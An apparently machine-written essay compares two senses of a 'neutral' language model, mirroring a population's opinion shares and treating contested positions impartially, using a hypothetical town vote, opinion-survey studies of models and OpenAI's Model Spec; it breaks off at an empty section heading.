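# Two meanings of a neutral language model: mirroring a population's views and treating contested positions impartially

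## What people mean when they call a language model neutral

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and uses them to generate text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about issues that divide their own societies, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether the rich should pay more tax. Many people want the answers to be neutral. In July 2025 the White House made "ideologically neutral" AI a requirement for government contractors, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that it remains unclear how to define neutrality for an AI model.

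"Neutral" has two common meanings when applied to a language model. It can mean that the model reproduces the views of some population, each as often as it occurs there, or that the model treats the sides of a contested question alike, however many people hold each. These two standards usually conflict, and it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

### The exchange between Altman and Carlson

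Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made such a shift in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson on 10 September 2025. Carlson asked whose morality OpenAI had put into ChatGPT. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Altman first said that OpenAI should try to reflect the collective moral view of its users. He then said that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", which he expected to change over time. He added that his job was to make sure OpenAI accurately reflected the preferences of its users for now, and eventually those of humanity.

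Carlson objected that humanity's preferences are very different from those of the average Middle American. He asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that was as much against gay marriage as most Africans are. Carlson cited no survey for his claim about Africans, but the same question could be asked about any population whose majority disagrees with the person answering.

Altman first said that there was a version of that, but then described something else. He said that individual users should be free to have a problem with gay people, and that if this is their considered belief, the AI should not tell them that they are "wrong or immoral or dumb", though it might suggest another way to think about it. He added that he probably had moral views that the average African would find problematic, and that he thought he should be able to keep them.

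Carlson had asked what view the AI would take, but Altman answered a question about how it should behave towards people who have views. An AI that matched a collective view on gay marriage would have to take a side at least some of the time, each time contradicting somebody's considered belief. To leave considered beliefs alone, it doesn't need to know how many people hold them. Later, when Carlson pressed him on assisted suicide, Altman said he did not think ChatGPT "should be for or against things", though minutes earlier he had agreed that its official position was that suicide is bad.

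Altman's two answers can also be read as consistent. The "weighted average" came up while he was talking about what ChatGPT allows, so perhaps he wanted humanity's morality to settle the rules of conduct and expected those rules to include leaving people's opinions alone. But the answers are compatible only as long as the population is tolerant. If most users came to want an assistant that scolded the minority, Altman would have to choose between the two answers.

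### From a corpus to an assistant

The interview also touched on how a model comes to express any views at all. Engineers start with a corpus, a very large collection of text that includes web pages and books. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this text piece by piece. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the text that actually came next, which is why it is called likelihood training. To write something new, the program picks a next piece according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers at different times.

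Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, five more questions, or the argument that would follow on an internet forum. Companies therefore add post-training, which uses example answers and ratings from people or other programs to turn the base model into an assistant.

Altman gave an example of why the second step matters. If a user asked an early model what year President Tucker Carlson was born, the model would give a year, because the correct reply, that Carlson was never president, was not the most likely response given the training data. He said OpenAI has since mostly trained this fault out. When the most likely continuation differs from the right answer, the company decides in post-training what the model should do.

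The same division applies to moral views. Altman recalled a colleague saying, in the early days of ChatGPT, that they were training the program to be the collective of all humanity, with both good and bad perspectives included. That describes the base model. Altman said OpenAI then has to align it to behave one way or another, and for this the company has written the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Carlson replied that the world's literature contradicts itself, since the Marquis de Sade has nothing in common with the Gospel of John, and asked how anyone decides between them. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and in the end "had to make some decisions", for which people should hold him accountable. He mentioned wanting the world's input, and users who had talked the company out of particular rules, but he did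 not describe choosing rules by counting how many people held each view.

Both stages of training can therefore make a model less neutral, in either sense. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sources of political bias, the training data and the people whose ratings steer post-training, and adds that this bias is often unintentional.

### Mirroring, impartiality and reporting

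Take a question on which people hold different views, and call any one of those views v. Let p(v) be the share of some chosen population that holds v. Let q(v) be the share of the model's answers that express v when somebody puts the same question to it a great many times. A model is mirroring that population if, for every view v,

q(v) = p(v).

Researchers on AI alignment call this distributional pluralism. The definition requires a reference population, meaning the people or texts whose views the model should match, and the choice of population matters. Altman named two within a few sentences, his users and humanity, and there is no reason to expect them to agree on gay marriage. The definition also applies to a whole set of answers, because a single answer that expresses only one view can't mirror a divided population.

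"Weighted average" is less precise than this equation and could mean at least two other things: the view that most people hold, or a midpoint between the views. Hardly anybody may hold the midpoint view, and it has no special claim to neutrality because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position.

Impartiality means treating the sides of a contested question by the same standard. Treatment includes whether the model adopts a side's view, how much space it gives that side, and how strong it requires that side's evidence to be. If the two sides were swapped, their treatment should swap too and otherwise stay the same. The treatment also should not depend on how many people hold each view.

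Both conditions are necessary. A model that always argued for the left-wing position, whatever the polls showed, would meet the second and fail the first. A model that always sides with the majority passes the first, as long as the sides swap their numbers along with their places, because it would have backed the other side if that side had been larger. A mirroring model passes in the same way. A defender of either model can therefore say, with some justice, that it applies one rule to everybody. Only the second condition excludes these two models, and much of the disagreement between the two meanings of neutral is about whether to accept that condition.

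Applying the same standard to both sides can still give unequal results. If measurements support one side's factual claim, an impartial model may report this, provided it would as readily report measurements that supported the other side.

Reporting is a separate activity. A model reports when it states how opinion divides without adopting any of the opinions.

Both meanings of neutrality apply to contested questions, but none of the definitions determines which questions are contested. Stray and colleagues restrict their study to disputes over values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, and leave out disputes of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in the version of the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, but adds an exception. The assistant should answer from the evidence when someone asks whether the Earth is flat, and should generally take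 no stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Without such a line, a mirroring model would call the Earth flat as often as the population does, and an impartial one would treat support for slavery as a position that deserves respect.

### A town that disagrees about cars

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 want to ban cars from the centre and 400 oppose the ban. Each adult asks the same model, in the same words, whether the town should introduce the ban, and the model knows nothing about who is asking. It could behave in at least four ways.

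The model could express each view in proportion, so that about 600 answers favour the ban and about 400 oppose it. If it draws each answer at random, the count will typically miss 600 by about 15. It could give the majority view every time. It could set out the case for the ban and the case against it and take neither side. Stray and colleagues had a model write answers of this kind for their experiment, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Or it could report that 60 per cent of the town's adults favour a ban and 40 per cent oppose it.

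Now reverse the shares, so that 400 adults are for the ban and 600 against.

| Behaviour | 600 for, 400 against | 400 for, 600 against | Mirroring? | Impartial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express each view in proportion | About 600 answers for the ban, 400 against | About 400 for, 600 against | Yes | No |
| Always give the majority view | 1,000 for | 1,000 against | No | No |
| Set out both cases | Both cases in every answer | No change | No | Yes |
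| Report the split | "60 per cent for, 40 against" | "40 per cent for, 60 against" | No, since it expresses neither view | Yes |

The first two behaviours must change which views the model expresses, but in very different ways. If the town stood at 501 to 499 and two supporters of the ban changed their minds, the proportional model would change about two answers in a thousand and the majority model would change all of them. Majority-following fails the equation badly, because q is 1 where p is 0.6, although people sometimes describe it as reflecting the public.

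The third behaviour need not change. In the fourth, the model has to update its figures because the facts have changed, but it still gives the correct number for each side and supports neither. So a model can be both accurate about a population and impartial between its members. Under either meaning of neutral, the model can know the poll and disclose it. The two meanings conflict over which views the model should express as its own answer and how much room it should give each view.

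However, people may take a reported fact as advice. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told that the current share is 30 per cent. Some readers will take this as an endorsement of the figure. They could also take "60 per cent favour a ban", in reply to "should the town ban cars?", as an endorsement of the ban.

Altman's second answer was that the AI should not tell people that their considered beliefs are wrong. Under the proportional behaviour, the model tells 40 per cent of the ban's 600 supporters (240 people) that the town should not have a ban, and 60 per cent of its 400 opponents (also 240) that it should. Mirroring therefore contradicts 480 residents, more than the majority model, which contradicts only the 400 opponents. Neither setting out both cases nor reporting contradicts anyone.

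A model could match the town's totals without contradicting anyone if it could guess each resident's opinion and agree with it. It would then give 600 answers for the ban and 400 against, exactly the town's proportions, and no resident would hear the other side. This is why q is defined in terms of the same question asked many times, and why the residents in the example are anonymous. This arrangement is close to what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which each user gets a model that shares the user's leaning. They list it among eight ways to approximate neutrality and mark it as failing on fairness, by which they mean the impartial treatment of all viewpoints.

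The definition of impartiality also leaves some cases unsettled. A model that refuses to discuss the ban meets the definition, because it treats both sides alike regardless of how many people support each. OpenAI nevertheless forbids its models to avoid a topic only because it is controversial, arguing that refusal is itself a kind of agenda and implicitly endorses the status quo, which in the town is that cars may drive through the centre. In one sample reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant responds to a user who insists that it pick a side by flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. If the coin is fair, a thousand residents would get about 500 answers for the ban and 500 against, whatever the town thinks. The whole set would be impartial, but each resident would get a one-sided answer. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that a model could be neutral in expectation and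 biased in a particular instance. Most people talk to an assistant one answer at a time, which is a reason to want impartiality within each answer as well as across the set.

The less obvious half of the conflict is over how much space each side gets, and it remains even when the model takes no side. In a 500-word answer that sets out both cases, an impartial model gives each side about 250 words, unless one side has more to explain. A model that allots space by numbers gives the ban's supporters 300 words and its opponents 200, and would have to rewrite the answer if the shares reversed. The difference is slight when both camps are large, and few readers would notice it, but it grows when a camp is tiny. If five adults want to ban bicycles as well, the model that allots space by numbers gives them two or three words, while the impartial model gives them as much space as each of the other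 camps.

### The two meanings in use

Researchers and companies use both meanings, sometimes in the same document. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) measures bias against population shares. It takes the share of each political leaning in American search results and in language models' answers, subtracts a benchmark share, and treats the difference, in percentage points, as bias. This difference is q − p in the notation above, except that it concerns the political entities an answer mentions rather than the views it adopts. The study uses three versions of p, based on averages of pre-election polls, the results of the 2020 election, and shares of media consumption. A model that looks unbiased against one of them may look biased against another.

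Stray and colleagues discuss the related practice of giving opinion surveys to language models and comparing the results with human answers, and remark that nobody argues that the distribution of human opinion is "neutral". That seems slightly too strong, since the other study, published two months earlier, had called departures from poll averages bias, although it used those averages as a benchmark without arguing that they were neutral. Stray and colleagues define a neutral response as one that wins as much approval as possible from the opposing sides while keeping the approval equal between them. In a footnote, they allow that approval in proportion to the size of each side may sometimes be preferable.

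OpenAI's published position since the interview has been much closer to Altman's second answer than to his first. In October 2025, a month after he spoke of a weighted average, OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and should be objective by default, with the user in control. Under the Model Spec of the same month, the assistant should present the context of a moral question without taking a stance and give the strongest arguments for each position. The same passage says it should allocate attention to positions "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance depends on how many people hold a view, or how many experts do, since OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts. A share very like p therefore helps determine how much room a view gets, under a rule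 that otherwise forbids taking sides. The sample answers do not show how this should work. The approved reply to a question about whether the wealthy should pay more tax gives each side one paragraph and includes no figures on how many people agree with either.

OpenAI rewrote the document a year later, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announces a reorganisation around five values, including human agency. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, models should still answer objectively by default, and users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user prefers. That last rule excludes the model that agrees with every resident of the town in turn. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz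 (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar overall, in philosophy and in practice.

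## The case for reproducing the views of a population

OpenAI now tells its models not to adopt a viewpoint on a contested question unless somebody asks for one. Some people favor mirroring a population's views because they doubt a model can do this. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) argue in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that any response to a subjective question, including a refusal, encodes an opinion and may influence what the user later believes. If they are right, a developer can't keep opinions out of a model and can only choose whose opinions go in. Matching the distribution of opinions among the public then seems fairer than letting the developer's staff choose.

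### Reasons for mirroring

A company that wants its model to set out the sides of the dispute over cars in the hypothetical town must decide how many sides there are, which arguments are good and how to word them. Its staff's politics can affect each decision. If the model is instead meant to mirror the town, the company chooses the population and the question, and a poll of the residents then determines the model's answers. An outsider can check whether the model's answers match the residents'.

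Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find a similar idea at the start of survey sampling. In 1897 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer described selecting people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that the investigator could not favour particular occupations or social classes. On this view, a sample is representative because nobody used discretion in selecting it. By 1910 Arthur Bowley wanted every member of a group to have nearly the same chance of selection. Chasalow and Levy suggest that statisticians may have stressed equal chance because it sounds fair and neutral.

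A mirroring model offers people the same kind of equality. Asking it about the car ban is like asking one of the 1,000 adult residents, each with the same chance of being picked. The two positions then get unequal weight, because 600 adults support the ban and 400 oppose it. An impartial model that gives the positions equal space gives each opponent one and a half times the weight of each supporter. Unless the two camps are the same size, a model can't give equal weight to both people and positions, and much of the case for mirroring rests on putting equality between people first.

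Mirroring also keeps minority views in circulation. A mirroring model often expresses the view of the car ban's opponents, which a model that always gives the majority view never does. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that preference training fits a model to the average human preference and so treats meaningful variation between people as noise. They also argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity because diversity is desirable in human societies.

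The least controversial reason to reproduce a population's views is practical. Researchers use language models to test survey questions before paying for a human sample, and to populate simulated societies. A model that always gave the majority view or always wrote a balanced essay would be useless for this. But simulation requires accuracy, not neutrality. An accurate simulation of a bigoted town would have to express bigoted views, so its success would not show that an assistant should answer the public in the same way.

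### Distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues call a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse human values and perspectives, and they define three kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if it mirrors a population's views. A model has Overton pluralism if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully takes on a perspective somebody specifies, such as that of a culture or a school of political thought.

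In the town example, a model with Overton pluralism presents both cases in every answer. A steerable model argues as a cyclist or a shopkeeper would when asked to. But the definition of steerability doesn't specify what the model should do when nobody requests a particular perspective, which is when people want it to be neutral.

Overton pluralism comes close to impartiality, because it includes a reasonable view whether 40 per cent of people hold it or 10. But the number of supporters can still affect whether a view counts as reasonable. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and Sorensen and colleagues propose polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A tiny minority, such as the five residents who want to ban bicycles as well, might then get no mention, whereas a mirroring model would express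 their view about five times in a thousand. A fully impartial model would give that view much more space.

Because a model that mirrors a population expresses opinions in proportion to how common they are, it will often express a common opinion even if the opinion is harmful, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers. The developer will usually choose that range, although mirroring was meant to limit the developer's influence. The developer would still have less influence than it would without mirroring, since the public's views would determine how often the model gives each answer within the range.

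### Measuring the distance from public opinion

Mirroring is unusually easy to test, because survey organisations have already measured p for thousands of questions. Researchers put the same questions to a model and compute how far q is from p. A common measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, summed over every view v.

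Suppose people divide 60/40 on a question and a model answers 95/5. The shares differ by 0.35 on each answer, so the distance is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35. This means 35 of every 100 model answers would have to change for the model to match the public. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and a distance of 1 means the model gives only answers that nobody in the population gives.

Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question with four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", where everybody answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, though the first is nearly right. So they use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers must move. The first model's answers must move one step and the second's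 three. To get a score between 0 and 1, they divide the distance by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1 and average over questions. The first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0. With only two options the two measures agree, so the 95/5 model scores 0.65.

A model's predictions can be a small distance from a population's answers and still misrepresent that population seriously. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a group that divides 70/20/10 between three answers and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model omits a view that one person in ten holds. A model that picks either of two answers with equal probability is also only 0.1 away from a public that divides 60/40, although it uses no information about that public. It would be 0.4 away from a public that divides 90/10, so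 it would appear to represent divided groups better than united ones.

### What the 2023 survey found

Santurkar and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to measure this distance on a large scale. They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on topics from abortion to automation. Pew's data gave them the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. They put each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter, excluding refusals.

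None of the models matched the public's views. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the country as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The best-remembered result is that newer models trained with human feedback were less representative of American opinion than base models, even though companies had used this training to bring models closer to what people want. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single option, and it assigned more than 99 per cent to approval of Joe Biden. When the researchers sharpened each group's opinions until almost only the most common view remained, the model's answers resembled those of liberals and moderates. It behaved less like the town's proportional model than like the one that always gives the majority's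 answer, and the majorities it matched were those within particular groups.

The base models matched moderate and lower-income people best, while OpenAI's tuned models matched liberal, educated and wealthy people best. However, the tuned model text-davinci-003 was a worse match than the base model davinci for both very conservative and very liberal people. The score for very conservative people fell from 0.772 to 0.661, and the score for very liberal people fell from 0.768 to 0.711. The tuned model was closer to very liberal people only because its match with very conservative people had worsened more.

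### What later work has changed

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, challenged the method. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, also reading off the probabilities of the answer letters. The models tended to pick the option labelled A, whatever its content. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

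A model that answers almost evenly will seem to represent whichever group divides most evenly, as the coin does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew questions as well. The groups that base models had appeared to represent best (moderate, lower-income, Protestant and Catholic respondents) gave the answers closest to even, and the groups they had appeared to represent worst (people over 65 and widowed people) gave the answers furthest from even. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that their results held when they changed the order of the options, so the two teams disagree about how much the order matters. Still, the findings about which groups base models represent look weak, because a model that answered almost evenly, without any opinions, would be expected to produce the same results.

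The finding about post-training has held up better. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with letters by having models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and having another model sort the answers into the survey's categories. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy, and also asked each model to state how the public's answers divide. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, for the public as a whole and six groups. Splitting the answers evenly between the four options would give a distance of 0.271.

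| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Stated split, base | Stated split, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models' answers were much closer to the public's than the post-trained models' were. But they were barely closer than an even split across the options, and one of the three base models did slightly worse than that. Still, their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options, and they reproduced the pattern of differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, at about 70 per cent of the real size. The post-trained models exaggerated those differences to about twice the real size, which looks like stereotyping.

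Nevertheless, two of the three post-trained models stated the split better than their base versions did. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, did best, at 0.142. Post-training seems to make a model worse at mirroring a population's views but usually better at reporting them. It is unknown whether this holds for the strongest models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

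The split of opinion a model states for a population can differ greatly from the split in its own answers when it simulates that population. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to simulate the people of particular countries and compared the split each model stated with the probabilities behind its actual answers. On 37 per cent of the questions from the World Values Survey, the most common answer in the stated split was not the answer the model was most likely to give. The paper also shows that a high similarity score may not reflect knowledge of a population. When one model stated splits without simulating anybody, Mongolia's were the second closest to them among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolia ranked so high because its people divide very evenly on the survey's questions.

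The newest models estimate public opinion with some precision. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated the results of recent European opinion surveys for particular groups, with a distance of about 0.06 between the estimates and the actual results. This figure cannot be compared directly with those for American economic opinion, because some surveys are easier to predict than others. Where groups clearly differed, the two models still gave exactly the national figure in 14 to 20 per cent of cases, so they sometimes treated a group as if it were the whole country.

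### Which population to mirror

All these distances depend on a reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask, "In creation of a general LLM, like ChatGPT, who is the target distribution?" but don't answer. There are at least five candidates, and each would produce a different model.

A country is the easiest population to measure because pollsters have long experience of sampling one. But a model with users in a hundred countries would need a hundred sets of answers, or it would give users everywhere the views of one country. The model's users are the people it affects, but their average opinion would shift whenever the company entered a new market or raised its prices. Choosing all of humanity, which Altman named as the eventual goal, would exclude nobody, but no survey can reach the whole world. The remaining candidates are the people who wrote the training corpus, each counted once,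 and the texts themselves, each counted once, which would give more influence to people who write a lot.

A developer who chooses to reproduce the views of all humanity still has to decide how much weight to give each person or country, because a "weighted average" of moral views is undefined without weights. Suppose that 70 per cent of adults support a policy in a country of 90 million adults, and 20 per cent support it in a country of 10 million. Support is 65 per cent if each person counts equally but 45 per cent if each country does, so the choice of weights determines whether a majority supports the policy.

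Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field makes this choice explicit. They classify studies by what the model should do (distributional, Overton or steerable pluralism) and by whose judgments define success. Those judgments can come from an undivided population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. Of 70 works on pluralism and related topics, only 29 pursued one of the three aims and specified a population whose opinions had been measured. Some fit more than one combination of aim and population, so there are 38 entries in total. Distributional pluralism accounts for 18 of these, of which ten refer to countries or regions, five to subgroups and three to an undivided population. Because all three categories consist of people, a model that matched the mixture of views in a body of text would not qualify unless somebody had checked it against what people say.

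A model can match a large population's views without matching those of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent prefer option A and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Asking for a "representative" model does not settle any of this, because Chasalow and Levy show that the word can mean typical, proportionate like a miniature, inclusive of every kind, or free from deliberate selection. In the town, the typical resident wants the ban, a proportionate sample divides 60/40, and an inclusive panel has a seat for the opponents of bicycles. A company could call a model representative if it did any of these things. Chasalow and Levy add that the word sounds both scientific and democratic, which gives it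 an authority that may be undeserved. George Gallup promoted his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as the "voice of the common man", but his early polls seem to have included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and poor people, partly because they did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

### Is a mirroring model neutral?

Stray and colleagues say that nobody calls the distribution of human opinion neutral, and this is largely true of researchers who measure or promote mirroring. Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark, and say that exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable. Sorensen and colleagues want more distributional pluralism, but chiefly for modelling populations, and they think it doesn't suit uses that need tight control over a model's behaviour, such as customer support. They come closest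 to claiming neutrality when they discuss Overton pluralism, which they say "may never be completely neutral" but can be fairer. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it.

Altman's first answer to Carlson came closer to treating mirroring as neutral. The argument about equal chances supports that view, since mirroring is neutral if neutrality means giving everyone an equal say. That meaning is reasonable, but it applies better to choosing who speaks than to deciding how to treat what they say. Courts, for example, draw jury pools at random so that citizens have an equal chance of serving, but they don't divide the hearing between prosecution and defence according to how many citizens favour a conviction.

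Chasalow and Levy also describe a case in which accurate data did not justify unequal treatment. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with census data on mortality. The difference in mortality was real, and unsurprising so soon after slavery. Activists replied that it could change, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the data. Opinions can have unjust causes too, and a model that repeats them to millions of people might help to preserve them. A defender of mirroring can reply that this objection allows the developer to correct the public's views. That is true, and anyone who accepts the objection has to explain who may correct them.

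A more immediate difficulty is that a user who receives a single answer can't see the distribution of views. A resident who asks about the car ban hears "yes" or "no" and can't tell whether 60 per cent of the town agrees or 99 per cent. Random samples have the same problem, because they are fair only on average. In 1939 the statistician Frederick Stephan observed that fairness on average is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

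One remedy is to state the split. Current models can do this fairly well, but it is reporting rather than mirroring. Another is to show several answers at once. If the model draws ten answers at random for each resident of the town, about one resident in six will see more answers against the ban than for it, although the majority supports it. Showing exactly six answers for the ban and four against would fix this, but no set of ten could represent the opponents of bicycles in proportion, because their share would be one twentieth of an answer.

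Post-trained assistants already tend to include several views in one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial questions to versions of Llama 2, five times each. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied. The post-trained version was more consistent and mostly presented both perspectives. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. So some of the variety that seems to disappear in post-training now appears within each answer, where a single user can see it, though without learning how many people hold each view.

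### The unedited base model

A developer might seem to avoid some of these difficulties by leaving a base model as it is. The argument is that a base model is neutral because it has learned from what people wrote and nobody has adjusted its opinions, so any bias comes in later, when a company trains it to behave. Sorensen and colleagues offer both theoretical and empirical support for part of this argument. If random internet users answer a question many times in the training data, likelihood training pushes the model to give each answer in proportion to how often it appears. In their tests on questions from international surveys, every base model was closer to the answers of Americans, Germans and Japanese than its post-trained counterparts were, though for GPT-3 the differences were sometimes slight.

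But being closer to the population's views than a post-trained model is a low standard, as the comparison with an even split shows. The argument also depends on a corpus resembling Kiaer's sample, which nobody's preferences had shaped. Engineers decide which text to collect and which to filter out, and people who write a lot online influence the corpus more than people who write nothing. Even before training starts, then, the corpus fails to meet Bowley's requirement of a nearly equal chance for everybody. Leaving the text alone would not make it a random sample, because a random sample has to be deliberately designed.

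A base model also has no single set of views independent of the prompt, because whoever writes the prompt helps to determine the opinions that follow. Grief-Albert and colleagues had to present their questions as an interview to get usable answers, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the order of the options could determine which population a model seemed to represent.

Leaving a model unedited is a poor way to restrain its developer, because the choices that shaped the training corpus still affect the model and are hard for outsiders to inspect. A developer that named its reference population, published the survey and reported how far the model's answers differed from the survey results would be intervening far more, but outsiders could check what it had done.

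## The case for treating contested positions impartially

Suppose the town's model mirrors the residents, and its developer has published the survey behind it. The 400 opponents of the car ban can check that the model argues against them 60 per cent of the time, as promised. They may still object that having fewer supporters doesn't make their case worse, so an assistant the whole town uses shouldn't argue against them more often than for them. People who want impartiality agree with this objection.

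### Why the number of supporters should not matter

Fisher and colleagues draw several reasons for neutrality from political philosophy. Neutrality leaves people free to make up their own minds, and it is a way to respect people of every viewpoint. It also suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure which view is best.

These reasons apply to small groups as much as to large ones. A resident who opposes the car ban because her mother can't walk to the doctor may have thought about it as carefully as anyone in town, even if nobody agrees with her. Someone who asks whether the town should ban cars usually wants to know the arguments for and against it, and the number of supporters mainly describes the residents.

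Defenders of mirroring say it gives every person an equal say. Opponents reply that the size of each camp should count when the town votes. In a referendum, the 600 supporters of the ban have 600 votes. A model that also argues their case more often while residents are deciding counts those supporters twice and helps whichever camp is ahead stay ahead.

Trust is a more practical reason for impartiality. An opponent of the ban who expects the assistant to side with the majority has grounds to doubt what it tells her about related facts, such as how much pollution the ban would prevent. An assistant that treats both camps alike can be useful to both if they see the treatment as fair. Researchers have tested whether people do.

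Another reason for restraint applies more to language models than to people. A resident with strong opinions reaches a few dozen neighbours, some of whom argue back, but a model can take the same side with everyone. If the town is split 510 to 490 in favour of the ban and the model's answer persuades one in fifty supporters to oppose it, about ten people switch and the majority disappears. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and decisions, sometimes even when people knew about the bias.

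OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument about which instructions a model should follow. OpenAI wants its models to follow a published order of authority among instructions. If they instead obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thinks good for society, the company argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that chose its model's opinions on euthanasia or taxation would be doing much the same.

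Impartiality has drawbacks. People tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, as Fisher and colleagues point out, and some regard attempts at neutrality as censorship. An answer that covers every viewpoint can also overload the reader.

### Equal treatment, equal coverage and equal effect

"Treating the sides alike" can mean at least three things. Equal treatment means the model applies the same rules to each side. It asks for equally strong evidence from each, describes each case as sympathetically, and is as willing to write a leaflet for one as for the other. Equal coverage means the model gives each side the same amount of space. Equal effect means the answer helps or harms each side's chances to the same degree.

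Equal treatment usually leads to roughly equal coverage, but not always. If the case for the ban is one simple point about air quality and the case against it depends on delivery hours, parking and bus routes, a fair answer may need 150 words for the first and 350 for the second. An answer can also give each side 250 words and still describe one of them with contempt.

Impartiality, defined as a single standard for both sides, doesn't require an answer to change equal numbers of minds on each side. Suppose the whole town reads a fair answer, and 50 opponents of the ban and 10 supporters change their minds. The arguments for the ban may be better, or fewer people may have heard them before. To make the effects equal, the model would have to present the more persuasive case badly, which few defenders of impartiality want.

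The best argument for calling mirroring neutral is probably that a mirroring model can answer everyone in the town without changing the balance of opinion. Suppose that an answer changes one mind in twenty among the people it contradicts, and none among the people it agrees with. A model that mirrors the town contradicts 240 of the 600 supporters and 240 of the 400 opponents. About 12 people switch in each direction, so the town stays at 600 to 400.

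The result depends on the model mirroring the same people who ask it questions. Suppose it instead reproduces a corpus in which 80 per cent of the text about city-centre cars favours a ban. Its answers then contradict 120 supporters and 320 opponents, so about 6 supporters turn against the ban and 16 opponents come to favour it. The town then has 610 supporters and 390 opponents. If residents keep asking, opinion will keep shifting until the town divides 80/20, like the corpus.

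### The father who stays out of the quarrel

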